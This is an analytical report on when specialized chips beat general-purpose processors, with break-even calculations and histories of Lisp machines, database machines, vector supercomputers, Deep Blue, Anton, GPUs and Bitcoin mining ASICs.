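These numbers are probably too high for an experienced company. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* notes that the $725 million assumes a company with no existing designs to reuse. The figure also includes software, so adding the full rewriting cost would count some of the work twice. However, IBS may overestimate manufacturing costs. It put the cost of a previous-generation Apple chip at $50, while Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* calculates about $40. A lower k raises the thresholds.

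AI chips are a special case because each one is expensive. Kowatek's *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* reports that industry experts told Reuters that designing one version of a custom AI chip could cost $500 million, and perhaps twice that with supporting software and hardware. If such a chip costs $833 to manufacture, a $500 million design has the same ratio of design cost to manufacturing cost as the original example, so the thresholds are the same. A chip that is more expensive to manufacture would need fewer copies to repay its design cost, provided that the general-purpose alternative is expensive as well.

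The largest buyers can also spread the design cost over a great many chips. OpenAI plans to install 10 gigawatts of custom chips by 2029, according to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*. If each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment draws two kilowatts, that is five million chips, and a billion-dollar design would add only $200 to each. This may help explain why higher design costs haven't stopped new designs. TechInsights reports that the number of new designs sent to TSMC's factories keeps growing, despite forecasts that design had become too expensive, but its count doesn't separate specialized chips from general-purpose ones.

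### Two extensions for tasks that change

None of these calculations accounts for changes in the task. Thompson and Spanuth note that frequent changes leave the maker less time over which to spread the fixed cost, but their formula has no term for this. This report adds the two extensions that follow.

The first is for tasks that may disappear. Suppose a task can disappear at any moment, with the same probability each year, and lasts four years on average. When it disappears, the specialized chip becomes worthless, while the general-purpose chip can be used for other work of equal value. In the earlier example with 81,000 copies, the specialized chip has to compete with general-purpose chips for 16.8 years. Its expected useful life over that period is 4 × (1 − e^(−16.8/4)), or 3.9 years. Over the same period, the general-purpose chips improve, and together they do as much computing as the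 first of them would do in 34.4 years. The specialized chip therefore has to be 34.4/3.9, or nearly 9, times as fast, whereas 2 times was enough when the task could not disappear.

More sales could make up for this risk by making each chip cheaper. The maker would have to produce about 470,000 copies for a 2-fold gain to be enough again. The required gain also rises less if the owner has no other valuable work for the general-purpose chips.

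The other extension is for tasks that keep changing into new ones, each of which needs a new chip. Suppose that a task stays fixed for L years, and that the old specialized chip is useless for the first d years while engineers redesign it. The new one then works for L − d years with a specialization gain of g. It does more work than a general-purpose chip over the same L years if g(L − d) is greater than L, which means

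L > d × g/(g − 1)

With a 10-fold gain and a redesign time of two years, the task has to stay fixed for more than 2.2 years. With a 2-fold gain, it has to stay fixed for more than four. Raising the gain from 10-fold to 100-fold only lowers the minimum to just over two years, whereas halving the redesign time halves it. No gain is large enough if the task changes faster than engineers can redesign the chip.

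This calculation ignores the steady improvement of general-purpose chips and the cost of each redesign. Including the redesign cost would make the limit stricter. The calculation also assumes that the owner doesn't run the new task during the redesign. An owner who runs it on a CPU in the meantime gets more done than with a CPU alone whenever the task outlasts the redesign, but has to pay for both kinds of chip.

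Redesign times may be getting shorter. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* says that an advanced chip usually takes two to three years from concept to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI's Jalapeño reportedly took nine months. If that were the whole redesign time, a chip with a 10-fold gain would need its task to stay fixed for only ten months. The real delay is longer, because the factory still has to make the chip and engineers must test it. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI finalizing custom AI chip design ahead of 2026 launch* points out that a first tape-out may also fail to produce a fully working chip.

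## Specialized computers that lost to ordinary microprocessors

Between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s, ordinary microprocessors (CPUs on a single chip) displaced several kinds of specialized computer. The makers of these specialized machines had sound technical reasons for building them, and not all of the machines failed for the same reason. The microprocessor itself began as a simpler way to fill a customer's order for calculator chips.

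### The 4004

Faggin, Hoff and colleagues (1996), who designed Intel's 4004, give a more complicated account of the Busicom order than *The Decline of Computers* does. Busicom planned a set of seven chip types that read their instructions from a permanent memory, so that the same set could run billing machines and cash registers as well as calculators. Hoff, Intel's liaison with the Japanese engineers, thought the set too complex. The chips needed so many connections that their packages would be expensive, and Intel had few people who could design them. Hoff proposed a single simple processor that would replace many of the dedicated circuits with sequences of basic instructions.

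Busicom's managers chose this design in October 1969. The 4004 had about 2,300 transistors, and its designers expected it to add decimal numbers at 80 microseconds per digit, roughly the speed of an IBM computer from the early 1960s. That was slow for a computer but fast enough to keep up with a person pressing keys.

Intel almost missed the wider market. Its contract gave Busicom exclusive rights to the 4004, and most people at Intel thought the chip was useful mainly for calculators. Faggin used one to control the machine that tested new 4004s, to show that it had other uses. When Busicom ran into financial trouble and needed cheaper chips, Intel lowered the price in exchange for the right to sell the 4004 to anyone except makers of desktop calculators. This brought Intel more customers for a general-purpose design that had first saved it design work.

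### Lisp machines

AI researchers long favoured the programming language Lisp. A Lisp program doesn't have to declare in advance whether a value is a number, a piece of text or a list, so an ordinary computer has to run extra instructions to check. In the 1970s, researchers at an MIT laboratory built a computer, the Lisp machine, that did these checks in hardware. In an early commercial version, four bits of every 32-bit word recorded what kind of data the other 28 bits held. Symbolics, founded mostly by people from the MIT laboratory, launched its first Lisp machine in 1981.

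*Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, describes the advantage Lisp machines had at launch. A short test program took 160 bits of instructions on the MIT prototype and 576 on the PDP-10, the large shared computer that Lisp programmers had previously used. Russell Noftsker, who ran Symbolics, said that passing a message between two parts of a program took 3.5 microseconds on a Symbolics machine and 1,000 on a conventional one, and that programmers became ten times as productive. Noftsker had a commercial interest in these claims, but for a few years customers agreed with him, and Symbolics could not build machines fast enough to meet demand.

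Symbolics's product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988. By then, a Symbolics computer cost between $36,000 and $125,000. A Sun workstation, built around an ordinary microprocessor, started at $14,000, ran Lisp well enough for development, and also ran other software.

Graylin and colleagues blame Symbolics' managers, who let engineers design their own monitors and delivered one major product two years late. But Texas Instruments, Xerox and Lisp Machines Inc. had different managers and also gave up on Lisp machines, so the companies probably shared a cause. In *The Lisp Machine*, Withington (1991) argues that the market was too small to pay for the latest chip technology, which left Lisp machines a few generations behind. Withington, who worked at Symbolics, also maintained that the machines still matched or beat the newest workstations on Lisp benchmarks.

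If that is right, specialization made Lisp machines faster, but only enough to offset their older technology, and customers paid several times as much for similar speed. Makers had installed about 7,000 Lisp machines in total by 1988. Under the break-even formula, even a chip with a 100-fold gain needs 83,000 copies when general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year. The shortfall is large, although the comparison is rough because the formula uses much later design costs.

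Small sales were therefore probably the main cause, and fast-improving microprocessors made the problem worse. Demand also shrank when funding from the US missile-defence programme known as Star Wars ran out. Many customers had been using that money to build expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgement.

### Database machines

A database machine sat between a company's main computer and its disks, and searched the records itself. Britton Lee (1982) advertised that its IDM 500 was based on hardware designed exclusively for database management. Some research designs used disks with a separate reading head for every track, so they could search many tracks at once.

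Database machines promised speed, but even insiders doubted the economics. In a 1995 discussion among database engineers, recorded in *Teradata; Ingres family*, Roger Bamford recalled of a similar project that nobody really believed special hardware was cheaper to build and that "it was just easier to sell." Many designs were also built for the wrong goal. In *Database Machine Morphology*, Boral and Redfield classified about twenty and found that most were meant to finish a single operation quickly, while almost none were meant to maximize the total work done for many users.

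Boral and DeWitt (1983) concluded in *Database machines* that highly parallel database machines were useless unless engineers found a way to get data off the disks faster. Processors were improving much faster than disks. If a disk delivers records only as fast as two processors can examine them, a machine with a hundred processors leaves 98 idle. Boral and DeWitt suggested reading many ordinary disks in sync or keeping more of the data in a large cache.

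Nine years later, DeWitt reviewed the prediction with a different co-author in *Parallel Database Systems* (DeWitt and Gray, 1992). They judged it fairly accurate about hardware but wrong about parallel databases. The special-purpose machines had failed, but companies such as Teradata and Tandem were selling successful parallel systems built from conventional processors, memories and disks.

These systems gave each processor its own memory and disks, and spread the records among them. To find every unpaid invoice, for example, each processor searched its own disks and sent only the matches over the network. Adding processors therefore increased the total disk speed too. The design also reduced interference between processors. DeWitt and Gray calculate that if each added processor slows all the others by 1%, the greatest possible speedup is 37-fold, and a thousand processors together do only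 4% as much work as one.

Customers didn't have to rewrite their programs for the new systems. They already wrote their queries in SQL, a standard language that specifies which records to find but not how to find them, so the database software could divide the work itself.

Britton Lee had installed only about 300 machines by 1985, according to Wikipedia's *Britton Lee*. It lost money in 1989, and Teradata bought it in 1990. Robert Epstein, one of its founding engineers, had already left to help start Sybase, which sold database software for ordinary computers. In a Computer History Museum oral history (2013), a Sybase insider attributes the software's speed to a "database operating system" that built on Britton Lee's work. The software ran as one program on standard machines and did much of what the computer's operating system would normally do. Jim Gray remembered it as about three times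 as fast as its competitors.

Better software was therefore the main reason special-purpose hardware lost here. Special circuits could add little speed while disk speed limited performance, and engineers could reproduce much of that improvement in a program that anyone could install.

### Supercomputers and the killer micros

A vector computer applies one instruction to a row of numbers. The Cray-1 of 1976 held rows of 64 numbers and streamed them through its arithmetic circuits, and its memory was fast enough to keep those circuits supplied. Such machines were the fastest computers on the market for weather models and weapons design.

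In October 1989 Eugene Brooks, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, announced the "attack of the killer micros" on Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. Brooks wrote that the best microprocessors were already faster than supercomputers on scalar code, which handles one number at a time, and would be faster on vector code too within a few years. He predicted that future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of mass-market microprocessors, with custom parts only for the network between them and for error correction. By Brooks's figures, a small computer with one of the newest chips gave about 70 times as much scalar computing per dollar as a supercomputer, and three to seven times as much on highly vectorized code.

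Several experts disagreed with Brooks. McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, reported programs that ran over 100 times as fast on a vector supercomputer as on a good microprocessor, and still took hundreds of hours there. McCalpin's main objection was that a vector unit has to move 24 bytes to or from memory in every clock cycle, and manufacturers had little reason to make ordinary chips do this because most buyers had no use for it. McCalpin also thought that nobody yet knew how to program a thousand processors well. In the same thread, Eric Raymond defended Brooks by arguing that chip speed follows the mass market because development money goes there.

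The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that machines with hundreds or thousands of microprocessors had taken top places in the speed rankings, though few people used them. Cray itself began selling a machine built from microprocessors in 1993.

When the Top500, a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, began in June 1993, about two-thirds of the machines on it used vector processors. Ten years later, about a tenth did. In June 1997, ASCI Red took first place with more than 7,000 Pentium Pro processors, a type also sold in desktop computers. By the end of 2004, more than half the machines on the list were clusters of fairly standard computers joined by a network.

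Brooks correctly predicted what would replace vector machines, but the change took longer than he expected. As late as 2002, the Earth Simulator, a Japanese vector computer, took first place on the Top500 list with about five times the speed of the runner-up, and held it for more than two years. The Top500 ranks machines by a calculation that needs relatively little memory traffic, so it understates the advantage McCalpin described.

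Specialized supercomputers lost mainly because general-purpose microprocessors improved quickly. The microprocessors improved partly because their designers adopted almost all the techniques of the supercomputers, as *The Dead Supercomputer Society* recounts, including a form of vector instruction. In this case, difficult programming held back the winning machines, because scientists had to split their programs among thousands of processors. A standard way for those processors to exchange messages, published in 1994, made the work easier.

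The original Connection Machine design failed more because it suited few tasks than because its circuits were slow. In the late 1980s, Thinking Machines sold a version with up to 65,536 tiny processors that all carried out the same instruction at once. This design suited a few very large, regular problems and wasted most of the machine on others. For its last model, the company switched to ordinary microprocessors with vector units attached. A machine of that model topped the first Top500 list, but Thinking Machines still went bankrupt in 1994.

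Specialized hardware returned to supercomputing after vector machines lost to ordinary microprocessors. By 2018, specialized processors, mostly GPUs, supplied more than half of the computing power newly added to the TOP500 list of supercomputers, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*.

### Deep Blue's chess chips

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It had 480 chess chips that generated legal moves and scored positions. Ordinary processors searched the first several moves of each line of play, and the chips searched the rest. Together they could examine about 200 million positions a second, far more than any personal computer of the time.

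Nine years later Deep Fritz, a commercial program, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, on a PC with two Intel processors. It examined about 8 million positions a second, one twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's rate, so better software must have made up for much of the difference in speed.

Chess programs had improved partly through methods such as null-move pruning, in which the program searches a position as if one side had skipped its turn. If that side still does so well that the opponent would have avoided the position, the program stops examining that line and spends the time on others. Other programs adopted the method in the 1990s, but Deep Blue did not use it. IBM's engineers could adjust the weight that Deep Blue's chips gave to thousands of features of a position, but adding a new kind of feature generally meant making a new chip. In 2020 Stockfish's developers replaced most of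 the free program's handwritten scoring rules with a small neural network that runs on a CPU, and users only had to download the new version. On an ordinary laptop, Stockfish now plays far better than any human.

Better algorithms were therefore the main cause, though faster PCs also helped. The comparison somewhat understates what the chips could do, because IBM retired Deep Blue after the match and never redesigned it, and a new chess chip could have used the better algorithms. The two machines also never played each other.

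Only some of these causes apply to AI. Lisp machines fell behind because their market was too small to fund new chips, whereas a specialized AI system can run on the same hardware as a general one. A general AI system could still overtake specialized ones by improving faster, as microprocessors overtook vector machines. New methods could also make a specialized system obsolete if its owners can't retrain or rebuild it in time.

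### Why Anton stayed ahead

Anton, a specialized computer from the private laboratory D. E. Shaw Research, has avoided losing to ordinary microprocessors since 2008. It simulates how proteins and other molecules move by calculating the forces on every atom, moving each atom slightly, and repeating. Each step covers about 2.5 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), so simulating one millisecond takes about 400 billion steps.

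The first Anton had 512 specialized chips. On a standard test with 23,558 atoms, it simulated about 17 microseconds a day, while general-purpose supercomputers managed a few hundred nanoseconds at most. Simulating a millisecond would take Anton two months and a general-purpose machine about a decade. In 2014, D. E. Shaw Research reported that Anton 2 simulated 85 microseconds a day, 180 times the rate of any general-purpose machine. In 2021, it reported a roughly 100-fold lead for Anton 3.

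Adding more ordinary computers doesn't close this gap, because each step depends on the result of the one before. The first Anton finished a step in about 13 microseconds, during which its chips had to exchange data several times. On an ordinary cluster, the messages alone could take that long. Anton's designers built a network for this one pattern of communication and circuits to calculate the forces between pairs of atoms.

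Anton's task has also stayed stable, because the laws of motion don't change and researchers mostly revise the numbers in the force calculations rather than their form. Each chip has programmable cores for the parts that do change. Anton arrived after the fastest period of CPU improvement had ended, and its makers have redesigned it twice with newer manufacturing technology.

Ten machines of 512 chips would use only 5,120 chips, about a third of what the break-even formula requires for a 100-fold gain at 8% a year. But the laboratory's founder, David Shaw, had made a fortune in finance and didn't need to recover the design cost from sales. The formula also applies only if a buyer can use several slower chips instead, which doesn't help a scientist who needs one long simulation.

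Anton's present lead is less certain, because the 100-fold figure dates from 2021 and GPUs have improved since then. When many short simulations are enough, scientists can also run them in parallel on ordinary GPUs. In 2024 researchers used a programmable, wafer-sized AI processor from Cerebras to simulate 200,000 metal atoms at over a million steps a second. That speed is comparable to Anton's, but the forces between metal atoms act only over short distances. Simulating proteins in water also requires calculating long-range electrical forces, and that work is harder to divide among processors.

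## How graphics processors became general parallel computers

Graphics processors survived the rapid CPU improvement that made Lisp machines and database machines obsolete, and they became less specialized over the same period. The first GPU, sold in 1999, could do little except render graphics. By 2012, researchers were training neural networks on video game chips from the same manufacturer.

### The fixed pipeline

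A 3D game stores each object as a mesh of triangles, and graphics hardware turns the mesh into a picture in a series of stages called the graphics pipeline. The first stage works on vertices, the corners of the triangles. It multiplies each vertex's position by a 4-by-4 table of numbers to find where it appears from the player's viewpoint, and calculates how much light falls on it. The next stage, rasterization, groups the vertices into triangles and finds which pixels each triangle covers. A third stage colours those pixels, usually by combining the light with a texture, which is an image, such as brickwork, stretched over the triangle. The last stage discards pixels hidden behind nearer surfaces and writes the rest to the memory that feeds the screen.

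NVIDIA's first successful card of this kind, the RIVA 128 of 1997, left vertex processing to the CPU. The GeForce 256 of 1999 handled all the stages on one chip, which NVIDIA called a GPU. In *Programmable Graphics Pipelines*, Lindholm (2026) describes designing the GeForce 256's vertex unit with one colleague in six months. The unit took up about 6% of the chip and was faster than the circuit board that did the same job in a top Silicon Graphics machine of 1996, at a thousandth of the cost.

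The unit followed a built-in list of about 150 steps that covered every case, rather than running software. About 60 option bits determined which steps to skip. A game developer could switch a light on or off, but could not add a step. To make a flag ripple in the wind, for example, the developer had to move the vertices on the slower CPU. Changing the list required a new version of the chip.

### Programmable shaders

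The GeForce 3, released in February 2001, let developers replace the fixed vertex calculation with their own short program, called a vertex shader, which the chip ran on every vertex. Lindholm gives three reasons for the change. First, game developers feared that their games would not stand out if everyone used the same built-in effects. Second, NVIDIA was planning advanced pixel effects that needed more flexible vertex processing. Third, each new option bit made the fixed unit more complex and added combinations to test. *Introduction to Shader Programming*, a tutorial of the period, also says that many games' effects looked alike on the fixed hardware. The GeForce FX extended programs to pixels around the end of 2002.

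Programmable shaders needed a standard interface as well as demand for new effects. Silicon Graphics had used programmable vertex processors since the late 1980s, and once allowed an important customer to write code for them. Lindholm, who worked there at the time, calls the result a disaster. Nobody maintained the code, and old programs were hard to carry over because the company used a different processor in every generation. NVIDIA's shaders had better prospects because Microsoft included them in DirectX 8, its standard interface between games and graphics chips. A developer could write a shader once and expect it to work on later chips and competitors' chips.

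Vertex and pixel programs still ran on separate circuits. The GeForce 7 of 2005 had 8 vertex units and 24 pixel units. When a scene had a few large triangles, it had few corners and many pixels, so most of the vertex units were idle. When it had many tiny triangles, the vertex units became the bottleneck, and up to three-quarters of the 32 units could be idle. No fixed ratio suited both scenes, and the designers did not know how complex each kind of program would become. The GeForce 8, released in November 2006 after more than four years of design work, had 128 identical cores that could run either kind of program.

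### Science disguised as graphics

Scientists had meanwhile noticed how much arithmetic these chips could do. *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021) reports that a GeForce 6 could perform 108 billion operations a second when a CPU managed 8 billion. But the chip accepted only graphics, so scientists had to present their problems as pictures. To add two tables of numbers, a programmer could store each table as a texture and have the chip draw a rectangle with one pixel per entry. For each pixel, a program added the matching entries of the two textures, and the programmer then read the answer from the finished image.

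Brook, which Ian Buck and colleagues at Stanford published in 2004, automated the work of expressing calculations as graphics operations. The programmer wrote an operation and specified the data to apply it to, and Brook translated the operation into a shader and stored the data as textures. Buck joined NVIDIA the same year and helped develop CUDA, a programming system based on the widely used C language. With CUDA, the cores of the GeForce 8 could run ordinary calculations that were not expressed as drawing triangles. According to GfxSpeak's *2007*, NVIDIA announced CUDA in November 2006, about six weeks after its competitor ATI announced a similar plan. KubeDojo's *Chapter 42* dates CUDA's release to developers to 2007.

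### How far new game effects explain the change

The usual explanation is that game developers kept wanting new effects, so the workload changed too quickly for fixed circuits. Development time supports this explanation, since the vertex unit of the GeForce 256 took 22 months from first work to finished product. Many studios released games in that time, each trying to make its games look different, and NVIDIA could not have made a new chip for each studio.

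Programmable and fixed stages can also be compared within the same chip. Lighting and colouring differ from game to game, and NVIDIA made these stages programmable. Finding the pixels inside a triangle, called rasterization, is much the same calculation in every game, and NVIDIA kept it in fixed circuits, as the rule about stable and changing workloads predicts. The evidence is a little circular, however, since a stage may look stable only because developers have no way to change it. In 2011 two NVIDIA researchers, Samuli Laine and Tero Karras, wrote a rasterizer in CUDA that bypassed the fixed one, which Lindholm takes as a sign that some developers wanted more freedom at this stage too.

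The mix of vertex and pixel work also varied from scene to scene, which helps to explain the unified cores. A changing workload explains CUDA less well. Games had given NVIDIA programmable cores and millions of customers to share the design cost, but the company deliberately extended those cores to science. From 2003, it took advice from Dally, who then led a Stanford project on parallel processors, about making the GeForce 8 useful for computing. In 2010, it added error correction and much faster 64-bit arithmetic in response to scientific users.

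Large sales to gamers did not guarantee that a parallel chip would become a general-purpose computer. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed another parallel chip, the Cell, which went into the PlayStation 3 in 2006. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* reports that the companies discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was difficult to program. NVIDIA helped create a university course on parallel programming, funded teaching centres, and built libraries of ready-made code. By 2021, over 600 scientific programs could use its GPUs.

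### What a GPU gives up

Thompson and Spanuth compare a server CPU with an NVIDIA GPU of the same period, the P100.

| | CPU (Intel Xeon E5-2690v4) | GPU (NVIDIA P100) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations in parallel | 28 | 3,584 |
| Clock rate | 2.6–3.5 GHz | 1.1 GHz |
| Memory bandwidth | 76.8 GB/s | 732 GB/s |
| Delay in reading the nearest cache | 5–12 clock cycles | 80 clock cycles |

The first row overstates the GPU's advantage. The CPU's 28 is the number of instruction streams it can run at once, but each of its 14 cores can also start two instructions per cycle that work on eight numbers each. Counting arithmetic units on both chips gives 224 for the CPU and 3,584 for the GPU, a 16-fold difference. That is closer to the speedups NVIDIA itself reported for ten suitable programs, which ranged from 5-fold for a plasma simulation to a little over 35-fold for a neural network.

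The last row, however, understates the GPU's weakness, because the GPU's clock cycles are longer. Eighty of them take about 73 nanoseconds, while the CPU gets its data in 1.4 to 4.6 nanoseconds. A GPU fills this delay with other work. The GeForce 8 could keep 12,288 threads (separate runs of a program) in progress, and when one group had to wait for memory, the core switched to another. The method came from graphics, where Lindholm mixed vertex and pixel work on the same core so that arithmetic for the vertices could use the time that pixels spent waiting for textures. A program that traces a payment from one record to the next has no other work to switch to, so it has to wait the full delay at each step.

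Programs with many branches run badly on GPUs for another reason. NVIDIA's GPUs group threads into bundles of 32, called warps, whose threads all carry out the same instruction at once. This spreads the overhead of each instruction over 32 calculations. But suppose a bank's program applies one 100-step rule to business loans and a different 100-step rule to personal loans. A CPU core takes 100 steps for each loan. If a warp contains both kinds, the GPU has to run the first rule with some threads switched off, then the second with the others switched off. The warp takes 200 steps, and half its capacity is wasted. If each of the 32 threads had a different kind of loan with its own 100-step rule, only one thread would work at a time, and the warp would run at about 3% of its full speed.

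So a GPU is general in a narrower sense than a CPU, and Thompson and Spanuth point out that most software is unsuited to GPUs.

### AlexNet

ImageNet was a yearly contest in which programs labeled photographs with categories such as "starfish" or "cowboy hat". The best program of 2011 got 25.8% of the images wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won with an error rate of 16.4%, using a neural network now known as AlexNet. They trained it within two weeks on two GeForce 580 gaming cards.

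The main methods behind AlexNet dated from the 1980s or earlier, and large collections of labelled images had existed since about 2005. Dally and colleagues argue that researchers had lacked only hardware fast enough to train a large network in a reasonable time. They work or have worked for NVIDIA, but another experiment supports their argument. Google researchers had used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats in images from the internet, and in 2012 a team repeated the work with 48 GPUs. Most computer vision researchers abandoned their older methods soon after AlexNet, and until at least 2017 every winner of the contest used neural networks on GPUs.

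According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, NVIDIA designed the GeForce 580's circuits for games and scientific computing, and didn't release a GPU explicitly designed for neural networks until 2016. Researchers could therefore try running neural networks on existing GPUs without waiting for a redesign. Cryptocurrency miners had also taken up GPUs by then, another use the designers had not planned.

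It was also partly luck that the matrix multiplications in neural networks suit a GPU about as well as drawing does. A promising method with many unpredictable branches would have gained little from the same cards, and researchers might have passed it over for that reason. AlexNet is good evidence that a flexible chip can perform valuable tasks nobody foresaw, provided they resemble the tasks it already does well.

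### Fixed circuits return

Neural networks soon became a large market, and matrix multiplication remained their central calculation as their designs changed. In 2017 NVIDIA began adding tensor cores, which are circuits just for multiplying small matrices. The V100 instruction that uses 77% of its energy for arithmetic runs on these circuits.

NVIDIA also reduced the precision of the numbers its GPUs used for neural networks. In 2012 the GPUs used 32-bit numbers. They gained fast arithmetic for 16-bit numbers in 2016, 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers in 2018, 8-bit numbers with fractions in 2022, and 4-bit numbers with fractions in 2024. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values, too few for most scientific work, but many neural networks can tolerate this low precision once they are trained.

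Dally and colleagues report that the peak speed of a single GPU at running neural networks rose 317-fold between 2012 and 2020. Its speed at 64-bit scientific arithmetic grew by about 35% a year over the decade, or 11-fold in eight years. The remaining factor of almost 30 came largely from features added for neural networks. That factor somewhat overstates the progress, because it counts an 8-bit operation in 2020 as equal to a 32-bit operation in 2012 and includes a doubling that works only if half of a network's numbers are zero.

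The latest chips are narrower still, because each serves one stage of running a language model. In the first stage, prefill, the model processes the user's prompt, thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Each of the model's numbers is used thousands of times after being fetched from memory once, so the limit is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. In the second stage, decoding, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For a single user, it must read all of its numbers from memory for each new token, so memory speed is the limit.

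To generate each token for a single user, a GPU must read the whole model from memory. A model with 31 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 31 gigabytes. The A100, NVIDIA's leading GPU of 2020, reads 2,000 gigabytes a second, so it could give one user at most about 65 tokens a second, however fast its arithmetic. Systems that serve many users can use each reading of the model for all of them, which raises the total output but not the speed that any one user sees.

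In 2025 NVIDIA announced the Rubin CPX, a GPU for prefill that is not yet on sale. Schilling reports in *Mit HBM4 anstatt GDDR7* that it should arrive in early 2027, with HBM4 memory instead of the GDDR7 first planned. The ordinary Rubin GPU also uses HBM4, so the two chips will differ less than NVIDIA intended.

In December 2025, NVIDIA paid $20 billion to license the chip company Groq's technology for use in decoding and to hire Groq's leaders. The resulting processor, the Groq 3 LPX, went into full production in August 2026 (Wheatley, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*, 2026). The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) gives its speed as 3,400 tokens a second on a model with 31 billion parameters, four times that of a competing system. A full rack holds up to 256 of these processors, so the figure is a poor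 guide to the speed of a single chip.

In NVIDIA's new data-centre system, Rubin GPUs still do the training and process the prompts, and Groq processors generate the answers. 凤凰网's *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX全面投产* (2026) reports that the system has seven kinds of chip and that NVIDIA presents the Groq processors as a supplement to GPUs rather than a replacement.

### The wheel of reincarnation

Engineers noticed a pattern like this long before GPUs existed. *On the Design of Display Processors* (Myer and Sutherland, 1968) describes an attempt to design hardware for a computer screen. Early screens went dark whenever the CPU stopped plotting points, so designers added a simple circuit that read a list of points from memory and kept redrawing them. They then let the circuit jump between lists, so that a program could change part of the picture. Next they added a way to reuse a shape in several places,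 and then some arithmetic to draw lines. Eventually the display circuit became a full computer. Myer and Sutherland then felt the need to add a simple second processor to relieve it, and that one started growing too. They called this cycle the "wheel of reincarnation".

The GPU's early history fits this pattern well. A fixed circuit took over vertex processing from the CPU. Designers then added dozens of options, made it programmable, and finally let programmers use a general programming language. NVIDIA then added new fixed circuits beside the programmable cores, including tensor cores and, from 2018, ray-tracing units.

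The rest of Myer and Sutherland's account fits GPUs less well. In their account, the display processor ends up so much like the main computer that it is hard to justify having both. They concluded that computing power is better shared by the whole system than dedicated to the display. GPUs became general without becoming like CPUs, and they still can't replace CPUs for programs that branch a lot. The new fixed circuits in GPUs also mostly serve a task other than graphics. Tensor cores began as hardware for neural networks, although games now use them too.

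Programmers disagree about whether the wheel is still turning. In the 2023 TUHS mailing-list thread *Origins of the frame buffer device*, Rob Pike, one of the developers of the Unix operating system, wrote that the wheel's bearings seemed to have "rusted solid" about ten years earlier. Another writer replied that GPU history shows it has kept turning, decade after decade.

The wheel doesn't explain why a turn happens at one time rather than another, and it fits chips that gain flexibility as well as chips that gain fixed circuits. The rule about stable workloads is more specific. It predicts programmable circuits for game effects, which varied with every title, and fixed circuits for matrix multiplication, which remained the core of neural networks even as network designs changed.

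Lindholm has proposed graphics hardware that would let engineers apply such a rule one stage at a time. Developers could replace any stage of the pipeline with a program. If the program did better than the fixed circuit, NVIDIA would drop the circuit from the next chip. If a program became important but ran too slowly, NVIDIA would build it into hardware. Lindholm doubts that this will happen without outside pressure, because it would require changing many parts of the chip at once.

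## Cryptocurrency mining: one fixed task and one changed on purpose

Bitcoin's central calculation has stayed the same since 2009. Miners relied on GPUs for little more than two years before chips built only for mining made GPUs unprofitable. The developers of Monero, a smaller cryptocurrency, object to specialized mining chips and have changed its calculation several times to make such chips useless.

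Computers around the world, rather than a bank, keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger. About every ten minutes, one of them adds a block of new transactions and earns new bitcoins for it. To win this right, a miner takes the block's header (a short summary of its contents), inserts a number, and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a hash function that turns any input into a fixed-length number that looks random. If the output falls below a target, the miner wins. If not, the miner changes the inserted number and tries again. Nobody knows a practical shortcut, so a miner's chances depend on the number of guesses per second. The target adjusts every 2,016 blocks to keep the pace at ten minutes per block, so a faster machine mostly takes income away from slower ones.

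This task suits special-purpose hardware very well because no guess depends on another, every guess takes the same few thousand operations on 32-bit whole numbers, and the chip needs almost no memory.

### From CPUs to ASICs

*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) describes four successive kinds of chip used for mining. The table adds a recent machine, the water-cooled Antminer S23 Hydro, with the figures its maker, Bitmain, advertises.

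| Machine | First use of this kind of chip | Guesses per second | Joules per billion guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU (Intel Core i7-990X) | January 2009 | 33 million | about 3,900 |
| GPU (AMD 7970) | September 2010 | 675 million | about 300 |
| FPGA board with four chips | June 2011 | 860 million | 45 |
| ASICMiner's first ASIC, 130 nm | January 2013 | 330 million | 7.6 |
| Antminer S9, 16 nm | mid-2015 | 13.5 trillion | 0.098 |
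| Antminer S23 Hydro | announced in 2025 | 580 trillion | 0.0095 |

Taylor gives no power figure for the CPU, so its entry uses Intel's rating of 130 watts. If the chip drew that much power, the energy per guess has fallen about 400,000-fold.

Only part of this gain comes from specialization, because the comparison is between a 2011 CPU and a 2025 ASIC. The first ASIC improved on the CPU about 500-fold, which understates the gain from specialization because the ASIC used a much older manufacturing technology. The remaining factor of 800 is the improvement from early ASICs to recent ones. Better transistors probably account for most of it, as Fuchs and Wentzlaff found for the chips they studied.

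Taylor also reports that the best chips of 2017 were 8,000 times as energy-efficient as GPUs. The figures for the AMD 7970 give a ratio of about 4,000, so the larger number presumably refers to an older GPU.

Miners used FPGAs for the shortest time. The four-chip board cost $1,060, while the AMD card offered more speed for the money, at $450 for 675 million guesses a second. The FPGA's lower electricity bill would have made up the difference in a year or two, but ASICs arrived after 19 months.

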